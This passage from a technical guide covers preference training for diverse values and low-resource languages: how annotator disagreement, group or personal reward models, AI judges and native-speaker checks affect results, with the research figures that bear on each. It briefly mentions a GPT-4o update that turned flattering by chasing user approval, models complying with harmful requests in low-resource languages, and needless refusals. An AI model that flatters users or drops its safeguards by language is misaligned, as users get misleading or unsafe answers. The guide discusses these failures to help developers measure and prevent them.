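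Zhang and colleagues instead had one model write all four answers together, instructing it to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Once the model has written one kind of answer, it is less likely to write that kind again. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%, although the researchers named neither value in the instruction.

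Four independently sampled GPT-4o answers to the test message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" all began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When GPT-4o wrote four answers together, one suggested talking through the task, another suggested starting with just five minutes of work, and a third said that slowing down for a conversation has value in itself.

To see whether this matters for training, the researchers took the opening prompts from PRISM and built three sets of answers. GPT-4o labeled each set as if it were an annotator who always favored one value, and the researchers trained Llama models on the labels. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged the trained 8-billion-parameter model to be closer to that value than the original model, after SFT and DPO. A result of 50% means training changed nothing.

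| Value to learn | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, contrasting answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |

Contrasting answers from one model worked much better than independent answers from 21 models in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, training method and model size. The exception was an attempt to steer the smaller model towards survival values with examples in its prompt. The result fits Pan and colleagues' proof that DPO does not train a model towards a response that never appears in the comparisons.

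An artificial annotator with one perfectly consistent preference labeled the answers and also scored the result. That makes the experiment a clean test of whether the answers vary enough to learn from, but real annotators are less consistent. Contrasting answers may also make less useful comparisons, because the model wouldn't normally write them, and Lambert's working assumption was that comparisons are most useful on responses it would.

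### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used the method to collect Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 choices, 66% of them in languages other than English. The annotators were a separate group of 3,603 people from the same five countries as the 15,000 survey participants. A data-labeling company paid them $28 to $90 an hour. Each choice was among four answers. In the first round of a conversation, three were contrasting and one was ordinary, and in later rounds all four were contrasting.

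Annotators had instructions to follow their own opinion and ignore what the company might want. The median annotator made 67 choices, compared with 19 in PRISM, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. With this overlap, researchers can see how opinion divides on a single request, which they can't do with one judgement per item.

The researchers wanted annotators who resembled each country's users of AI, but even with this budget, 69% of the Indian annotators were men, and about 82% had completed at least a first degree or its equivalent. People over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software. After a second wave of recruitment, the researchers selected 2,215 annotators who roughly matched targets for age, gender and ethnicity, but they couldn't balance education.

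Annotators had to know English, a requirement like NVIDIA's, because the task instructions were in English and they had to explain some of their choices in English so that the vendor could check them. The dataset therefore contains judgements from native speakers of Portuguese and Hindi, but none from people who speak only those languages.

### Ratings from the United States and Germany

The studies so far examined what people prefer. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, also trained models on different groups' judgements. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each read five prompts, each with a response. Participants rated every response on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings.

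About three people rated each response, and they disagreed in 85.3% of cases. Any difference on the five-point scale counts as disagreement, so the rate can be high without deep conflict. If three people all find a response toxic, and each tosses a coin to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree", they will disagree 75% of the time.

The differences between groups are more informative:

- Men rated responses 18% less toxic and 20.9% less stereotypically biased than women did.
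- Conservatives rated them 27.9% more sensitive than liberals did, and about as much more emotionally aware.
- Black participants rated them 58% more sensitive and 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.
- People aged 51 to 60 rated them 40.6% less helpful than people aged 18 to 30 did.

These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe changes in the odds of a higher rating, not in the average rating.

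Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the results. Models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 points less toxic than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings gave 0.049 points more emotional awareness than training on conservatives', and training on white participants' ratings gave 0.046 points more than training on Black participants'. The choice of group had an effect, but a much smaller one than training itself, since training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 points.

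Here, "more emotional awareness" means more as judged by GPT-4o-mini. Conservatives and Black participants had a different idea of what counts as emotionally aware, and the models trained on their ratings might have scored higher if those participants had been the judges. The experiment shows that annotators' views carry over into the model, but it can't show that one group's ratings make a better model.

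### Keeping disagreement or voting it away

The same study compared five ways of handling disagreement. The third column shows what remains of the ratings under each method if three people rate a response's toxicity as 1, 1 and 5.

| Method | Change in toxicity | What remains of 1, 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 | 1, 1 and 5 |
| Average, rounded | −0.229 | 2 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 | 1 |
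| First rater only | −0.146 | 1 or 5 |
| Unanimous items only | −0.039 | Nothing |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains information about safety that voting discards. In the example, the vote discards one person's rating of the response as extremely toxic.

The amount of data may explain part of the gap. Keeping every rating leaves about three times as many training labels as keeping one per response, and requiring unanimity leaves only about 15% of responses. With three raters and five options, many responses have no majority, so voting suits this design poorly. But averaging also leaves one label per response, and it did about as well as keeping every rating. The benefit therefore seems to come from recording how strongly the minority objects, which an average retains in weakened form. Coarser scales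 lost information in a similar way. Toxicity fell by 0.198 when the five points were reduced to a yes or no, compared with 0.242 on the full scale.

It is unclear how far these results extend to ordinary chat. All the prompts concerned gender, and many came from collections designed to provoke bad answers. The responses came from a single model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person. Participants rated one response at a time, so the researchers had to turn the ratings into pairs for DPO. Two people can agree on which of two responses is better but give different ratings because one uses the top of the scale more freely. Reducing toxicity is also only one aim, and a model could achieve it by refusing every question about gender.

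### Language, values and care

A comparison records which response an annotator chose, but not why. If most American annotators prefer one bear story and most Icelandic annotators prefer another, the difference has at least three possible explanations, and each should be handled differently.

| Cause | Example | How to test for it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | The Icelandic version of the first story has clumsy grammar | Have the same bilingual people judge both versions | Get better Icelandic responses and fluent judges |
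| Values | The bear in the first story defies its parents | Have several groups judge the same text, more than once | Decide whose preference the model should follow |
| Skill or care | The annotator missed that the story has no seal | Repeat some pairs and add some with an obvious answer | Train the annotators or collect more judgements |

None of the studies isolates all three. PRISM uses only English, so bad translations can't explain its regional differences, though some participants may have read English less well than others. Community Alignment used attention tests in which only one of the four answers was relevant to the request, and removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed its quality checks. This reduces carelessness but doesn't separate language from values. The survey let Indian participants choose between Hindi and English, so the two groups probably differed in education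 and region as well as language. CARE changed the judges and the topics at the same time.

A common statistical remedy gives each annotator a reliability, *c*, in the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(annotator chooses A) = σ(*c* × (r_A − r_B)).

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) explains that a larger *c* means an annotator's choices follow the shared scores more closely. When two responses' scores differ by 1, an annotator with a *c* of 3 picks the higher-scoring response 95% of the time, while one with a *c* of 0.2 does so 55% of the time, which is close to guessing. The model can then give less weight to careless annotators.

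The formula doesn't distinguish a careful annotator with unusual values from a careless one. If the careful annotator agrees with the others about grammar and facts but consistently disagrees about religion, her choices follow the shared scores only loosely. She therefore gets a low *c*, and her views on every subject lose influence. To tell the two apart, a team needs each annotator to judge the same responses more than once, since a careless annotator will contradict herself.

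Asking annotators the same question again does not reveal whether they interpret it differently from one another. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each would answer consistently and pass every repeat test. The remedy is a clearer question. Repetition is better at identifying people who have no settled opinion. The researchers cite a 1964 study by Philip Converse, in which many people's answers to the same political questions varied almost at random from one interview to the next.

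They suggest repeating items in later sessions, rewording some and shuffling the order of the responses. If an annotator's choice changes with the wording or the order, the team shouldn't train the model on it as though it reflected the annotator's values. If annotators choose consistently across these checks but still disagree with each other, the team has a real conflict to settle.

### One averaged model

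The simplest approach is to pool everyone's comparisons and train one model. This works well where people want the same thing, and PRISM's survey suggests they do for factual accuracy, clear writing and helpfulness. Pooling also cancels random errors, needs no personal information, and gives everyone the same assistant, which makes testing easier.

On contested questions, though, pooling annotators' preferences pushes the model towards giving everyone the majority's answer. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a religious answer to the message about a loss, and 40% prefer a secular one. The reward model learns a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Under the KL-penalized objective, the best policy multiplies the odds of the religious answer by e^(0.41/β). With a β of 0.1, that is a factor of about 58, so a policy that started with even odds would give the secular answer less than 2% of the time.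 Actual training stops short of this optimum but moves in the same direction.

A team can change the rule for combining judgements. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to members of a minority when a text particularly affects that minority. *Hidden Consensus* points to methods such as MaxMin-RLHF, which prioritise the worst-off group. Suppose 80% of users rate one answer 9 and the other 20% rate it 2, while the same two groups rate a second answer 7 and 6. The first answer has the higher average, 7.6 to 6.8, but the second has the higher minimum, 6 to 2. Neither rule is neutral, since using the minimum gives a small group great influence, and someone has to decide which groups count.

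### A model for each group

Ouyang and colleagues also propose models that adapt to the preferences of particular groups, so that communities with different values can each use their own. The American and German study suggests this is technically possible, since a group's ratings measurably changed the model. A group can also pool its data, which matters for a language community that can afford only a few thousand comparisons.

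The main objection is that members of the same group disagree with each other. In Ali and colleagues' study, agreement on toxicity within each group was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44. An average over women or over conservatives therefore differs from the ratings of many women and many conservatives.

Grouping people by country works no better. In *DVMap*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) used entropy to measure how much answers to the World Values Survey vary. Entropy is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1.10 if three answers are equally common. Among Americans, it was above 1 for nearly half of the questions. Religion, income or occupation predicted some values better than country did.

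Zhu and colleagues responded with finer groups, defined by 11 traits such as age, religion, income and education. They trained a model to predict a person's answers from this profile. For each question, they kept only profiles whose members all agreed, but about two thirds of the people had a profile that nobody else shared, so this filter could not exclude them. The trained 8-billion-parameter model predicted 48.6% of answers correctly, compared with 48.5% for GPT-4o without the training. Even with 11 facts about a person, about half of these predictions were wrong, so a model that relies on such facts will often stereotype people.

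A model made for one group can still affect people outside that group, and no amount of data solves this problem. Ouyang and colleagues note that someone must decide which groups to represent and how people can opt out.

### A model for each person

Personalization avoids stereotypes by learning from each user's choices, so nobody has to decide who belongs to which group. It also fits PRISM's finding that no model was most people's favorite.

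Personal reward models have little data to learn from. The median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 choices. If a user prefers religious answers 60% of the time, 67 choices estimate that rate with a standard error of about 6 points, which is barely enough to distinguish a real preference from none, and this covers only one trait. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A personal model therefore has to start from a shared one and learn only a few adjustments, so the annotators whose choices trained the shared model still determine most of the personal model's behavior.

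Learning each person's preferences also makes sense only if those preferences exist. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend it when annotators have stable differences in values, but not when they understood the question differently or had no opinion. In those cases, the system would adapt to answers that depended on how the question happened to be worded.

People may also prefer things that are bad for them. Kirk and colleagues mention participants who wanted more humanlike models despite evidence of harm. Participants' wishes also conflicted. For example, some wanted a model to argue a political side, while others wanted neutrality. The flattering GPT-4o update resulted partly from following users' immediate approval. Such a failure would be harder to notice if each person had a separate model, because no two users would see the same behavior.

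A team could combine these approaches by using pooled comparisons for facts and writing quality, setting common limits on harmful answers, and letting users choose a tone or perspective where reasonable people differ. This takes far less data than training a separate reward model for each user, and it lets users see the choice that affects them.

To do any of this, a team has to know who made each judgement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* recommends choosing annotators who reflect the intended users and publishing each person's labels instead of only the combined result. It also reports that, since 2022, developers of major models have almost entirely stopped describing their annotators' backgrounds. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whose preferences a model has learned, and a team that reuses the data can't correct for them.

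## Checking the result in the target language

After repeating the procedure in Icelandic, a team has the SFT model it started from and the policy that preference training produced. The replication has succeeded if Icelandic speakers prefer the policy's answers and the training hasn't damaged anything else they need. Native speakers should compare the two models first, because the team also needs their judgements to check an AI judge.

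### A blind comparison with the SFT model

In a blind comparison, native speakers read a prompt and one answer from each model, in random order and without knowing which model wrote which. The prompts should be new, and the judges shouldn't be the people whose comparisons trained the reward model. The preference-trained model must be compared with the SFT model, because a win over another company's model is weak evidence of what preference training did, as the earlier example of Aya 23 and Llama 3 showed.

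In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) ran a very large test of this kind in Basque, a language about a thousandth as common as English in a large public web archive. For 14 days, anyone who spoke Basque could submit prompts on a website and compare two models' answers. About 1,680 people cast 12,890 votes. They voted separately on the content and on the quality of the Basque, with ties allowed, and answered a third question about overall quality if the two votes conflicted. Prizes for activity attracted more volunteers, but also some who voted carelessly to win. The researchers used automatic rules and manual review to find and ban these users.

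The study tested ways of teaching Basque to Llama 3.1 without any preference training, so it offers an example of how to evaluate a model but no evidence about RLHF. The table shows some of the results. A higher arena score means that volunteers preferred the model's answers more often.

| Model | Content | Language | Overall | Basque benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 766 | 783 | 722 | 50.8 |
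| The same model after training on Basque text and on instructions in both languages | 1047 | 1038 | 1050 | 62.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct after training on Basque text and English instructions | 1127 | 1083 | 1141 | 77.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1150 | 1082 | 1153 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4o | 1183 | 1093 | 1188 | 81.5 |

The separate votes showed that the adapted 70B model wrote Basque about as well as the two commercial models but trailed them on content. A single overall vote would have hidden this difference. Few teams can recruit 1,680 people, but a team comparing only two models needs far fewer votes.

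### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose that native speakers make 400 decided comparisons, leaving out ties, and the policy wins 220 of them, or 55%. The 95% interval for its win rate *p* after *n* decided comparisons is approximately

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

which here is 55% ± 4.9, or about 50% to 60%. The result just about rules out no improvement. If the true win rate is 55%, nearly half of all tests this size will fail to rule it out. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 55%, the team needs about 780 decided comparisons. For a true rate of 60%, about 200 are enough.

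Ties increase the number of comparisons needed. In Hou and colleagues' test of ChatGLM, 55% of comparisons were ties. At that rate, it takes about 890 comparisons to get 400 with a winner, which is 74 hours of work at five minutes each.

The formula also assumes that the comparisons are independent. If the 400 comparisons come from only 40 prompts, with ten judgements each, they contain less information. With a correlation of 0.2 between judgements of the same prompt, they are equivalent to about 400 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or 143, independent comparisons, and the interval widens to about 47% to 63%. It is better to use 400 different prompts and spread them over several judges.

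### Public votes by language

Public arenas such as Chatbot Arena offer human judgements for free, but most of the votes are in a few languages. LMArena (2025), which runs that site, released about 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025. According to Anugraha and colleagues, 52% were in English, 10% in Polish, 7% in Russian and 5% in Chinese. That leaves about 36,000 for around a hundred or more other languages. Each of these would have, on average, at most a few hundred votes to cover the 1,378 possible pairs of 53 models.

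English used to dominate even more, making up 77% of conversations up to January 2024, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2024). Chinese was the only other language to reach 2%. *Search Arena* (2025), a collection of votes on models that search the web, is 58.3% English, 11.8% Russian and 7.0% Chinese.

An overall ranking from such votes mostly reflects English prompts, and people who write in other languages may disagree with it. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analyzes votes on 23 models from the 2025 release. Claude Opus 4 in reasoning mode was stronger overall than Gemini 2.0 Flash, but Gemini did much better against it when people wrote in languages other than English. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, two randomly drawn language groups favored different models 42% to 47% of the time. Some of this disagreement is probably due to chance, since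 the 2,565 Chinese votes average only about ten per pair of models.

A public body can fill such a gap. The French government's arena, described in *compar:IA* (2026), has collected over 250,000 votes. But arena votes usually compare finished models from different developers, so a team can use them to learn what preference training did only if it also enters its SFT model.

### An AI judge, checked against people

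People can't judge every version of a model during development, so most teams also use an AI judge. Many teams never check that judge in the target language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings...* (2026) reviews 33 papers. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with people or reference answers in at least one language, sometimes only in English. Eight papers had no such check.

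One way to test a judge is to check whether it gives the same verdict on the same content in every language. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five models by asking them whether reference answers from five tasks, covering 25 languages in all, were correct. Consistency across languages was low, with an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It was lowest in languages with little training data, and neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved it.

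Kappa can make a judge look worse than it is, though. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers to a reading test and had a kappa of only 0.14, which implies that its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96% of the time. Llama 3.3's low kappa on mathematics does reflect a real failure. It accepted 64% of the answers with a kappa of 0.10, which implies that its verdicts matched only about 59% of the time. All the answers were meant to be correct, so the experiment can't show whether the judges would notice a wrong one.

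A consistent judge can still disagree with people. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 AI judges with human verdicts on 2,205 pairs of answers in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. People had judged each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched 68.8% of the verdicts. It was the only judge to beat the baseline of 66.0%, the score from always giving the most common human verdict for each language and criterion. This baseline is hard to beat because people called many pairs ties, while the judges tended to pick a winner. Newer models may do better, and only one person labeled each pair, so some mismatches may be human errors.

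Asking several AI judges doesn't solve the problem, because they make the same mistakes. The five best judges agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.46) more than with people (0.28), and their majority vote was slightly worse than Gemini alone. Explanations don't help much either. People who read only the explanation for a wrong verdict could identify that verdict 87% of the time, so the reasoning still sounded coherent.

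Other studies give anything from reassuring to alarming results:

- In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese judged about 100 pairs. Leaving out ties, the AI judge picked the same winner 88% to 93% of the time.
- *Turning Speech Language Models into Multilingual Listeners* (2026) reports on native speakers of eight languages. They agreed with the judge 75.6% of the time when one model was compared with a baseline and 52.4% of the time for another model. Kappa was 0.19 in both cases, so the higher figure mostly reflects a more one-sided contest.
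- For Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia, AI judges that compared answers in pairs ranked the models in the opposite order from native speakers, according to *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026). Judges that scored one answer at a time came closer.
- In *M-GATE* (2026), the average score of three judges correlated well with that of three people (0.78), and no worse for languages with little data. But the judges read only English back-translations, so they never saw the wording in the other language.

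A judge's random errors and its biases affect a win rate differently. If a judge is right with probability *a*, whichever model deserves to win, a true win rate of *p* turns into

*a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *p*).

With *a* at 75%, a true win rate of 60% is measured as 55%. Random errors therefore hide part of an improvement, but more comparisons can make up for that. If bias creates an improvement that isn't there, collecting more comparisons only makes the false result look more certain.

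The most relevant bias is towards length, because preference training often makes answers longer. In Mikhailov and colleagues' data, AI judges and people chose the longer answer about equally often when lengths were similar. When one answer was at least twice as long, the judges chose it as better overall 9.1 points more often than people did. A team should therefore look separately at pairs of similar length.

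The evaluation should also run each pair in both orders, since the judges kept their verdict after a swap only 64.8% of the time on average. Anugraha and colleagues always put GPT-4.1 mini's answer first to save computation, which they note gave it an advantage over their own models. The judge should come from a different family than the models under test, because most judges in PRIMEAPE favored related models. It should also not be the model that supplied the training reward, since training directly raised the scores that model gives.

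To validate an AI judge, the team can have at least two native speakers compare the same 200 or so pairs of responses from its own two models. The AI judge should agree with each person about as often as they agree with each other. It should also produce a win rate similar to theirs, because a judge can agree often and still favour one model. Good results in English don't make up for failing these checks in the target language.

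### Knowledge and reasoning before and after

Knowledge and reasoning tests can reveal damage like InstructGPT's losses on reading and translation. The team should run them on the SFT model and the policy with identical settings. M-RewardBench doesn't serve this purpose because it tests reward models.

Tests originally written in the target language are the best choice. In Sainz and colleagues' study, models' average scores on Basque benchmarks correlated strongly with their places in the volunteers' ranking (rank correlations above 0.8), especially on tests originally written in Basque. Spanish benchmarks showed no correlation on average.

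That doesn't mean benchmarks can replace the volunteers. The models ranged from one that could barely write Basque to GPT-4o, and models that far apart are easy to rank. The SFT model and the policy are much closer in quality. Adding instruction data to the Basque training raised arena scores by nearly 100 points but hardly changed benchmark scores. Volunteers also preferred GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though Claude scored higher on every Basque benchmark used to test both.

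The team should also test the languages that the model already handled well. Training the Llama chat models on Basque made them worse in English and Spanish, and the decline was smallest when the training mixture included English instructions. Most Basque speakers also use Spanish, so they would notice if the model's Spanish got worse.

### Natural wording in the right language

Answers in the wrong language are the easiest fault to count. A language identification program can label every answer, and a person only needs to check the doubtful cases, such as very short answers or ones that mix languages. Some prompts, such as translation requests, should get an answer in another language.

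Unnatural wording is harder to detect because AI judges are particularly unreliable at rating naturalness. The five best judges in PRIMEAPE had a kappa of 0.47 with each other on naturalness, but only 0.24 with people. In the Bashkir study, the judges' scores for language quality had no statistically significant correlation with native speakers' scores. The judges also bunched their scores in the middle of the scale, putting the best model only 0.76 points ahead of GPT-2 on grammar, while native speakers put it 1.78 points ahead.

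A fixed correction to a model's scores would not remove this bias, because its direction and size vary. The review of 33 papers cites evidence that GPT-4 scored too generously, especially in languages with less training data. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), GPT-5.2 mostly scored more harshly than native speakers of ten African languages, and the gap varied by language.

Native speakers should therefore judge wording as a separate question, as the Basque volunteers did. But scores from different languages aren't comparable. Annotators called 95.1% of the French pairs in PRIMEAPE equally natural, but only 2.5% of the Hindi ones. The models may have been closer in naturalness in French, or the small annotation teams may have used the tie option differently.

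### Safe conduct in the target language

Safety training is mostly in English, and it doesn't carry over reliably to other languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the research, notes that models may refuse a harmful request in English but comply with it in a language with little training data. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that tests of leading open models exposed failures that English-only tests had missed. Prompts adapted to local circumstances revealed some failures that direct translations did not.

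One possible reason is how models represent such requests. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that translated and localized prompts in the same language had similar internal representations, but that both were only weakly connected to the patterns linked to safety in English. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that a translated English test set is too narrow and that native speakers should write some of the prompts.

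A safety test needs clearly harmful requests, similar-looking harmless ones to reveal needless refusals, and a category for answers that miss the point. In the Basque study, the original 8B chat model gave unsafe answers to 8% of the harmful Basque prompts, and the version trained on Basque text and English instructions did so for 24%. Sainz and colleagues explain that the original model understood so little Basque that its answers were often incoherent but harmless. With the 70B model, which understood more to begin with, the rate fell from 20% to 4%. All the published rates are multiples of four, which would fit a test with only 25 harmful prompts, in which case 8% would be two unsafe answers and 24% would be six.

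*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) avoids this confusion by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to prewritten answers. This separates the model's preferences from its ability to write, but it doesn't show what answer a user would receive.

Side-by-side comparison works badly for judging safety. In PRIMEAPE, people rated 94.6% of the safety comparisons as ties. Three AI judges matched only 6% of the human safety verdicts in Yoruba because they almost always picked a winner. It is better to label each answer separately as safe, unsafe, a needless refusal or irrelevant.

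### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Answers are longer but native speakers don't find them better | The annotators, reward model or AI judge favored length | Balance lengths in the comparisons and check win rates on pairs of similar length |
| Phrasing sounds translated | Translated answers in the training data, or an AI judge that prefers them | Replace them with answers written in the language and have native speakers judge the wording |
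| The reward rises but human ratings stay flat | Over-optimization | Go back to an earlier version of the policy or collect fresh comparisons |
| The AI judge reports a win and native speakers don't | Judge bias, or too few human comparisons | Check the interval first, then try a judge from another family |
| Answers switch to English | Too few examples in the target language, or a reward model that ignores the switch | Add examples and penalize the wrong language |
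| Chat improves but knowledge scores fall | The policy has moved too far from the SFT model | Strengthen the KL penalty or mix in ordinary text |
| Few unsafe answers but many irrelevant ones | The model doesn't understand the requests | Train on more text in the language, then repeat the safety test |
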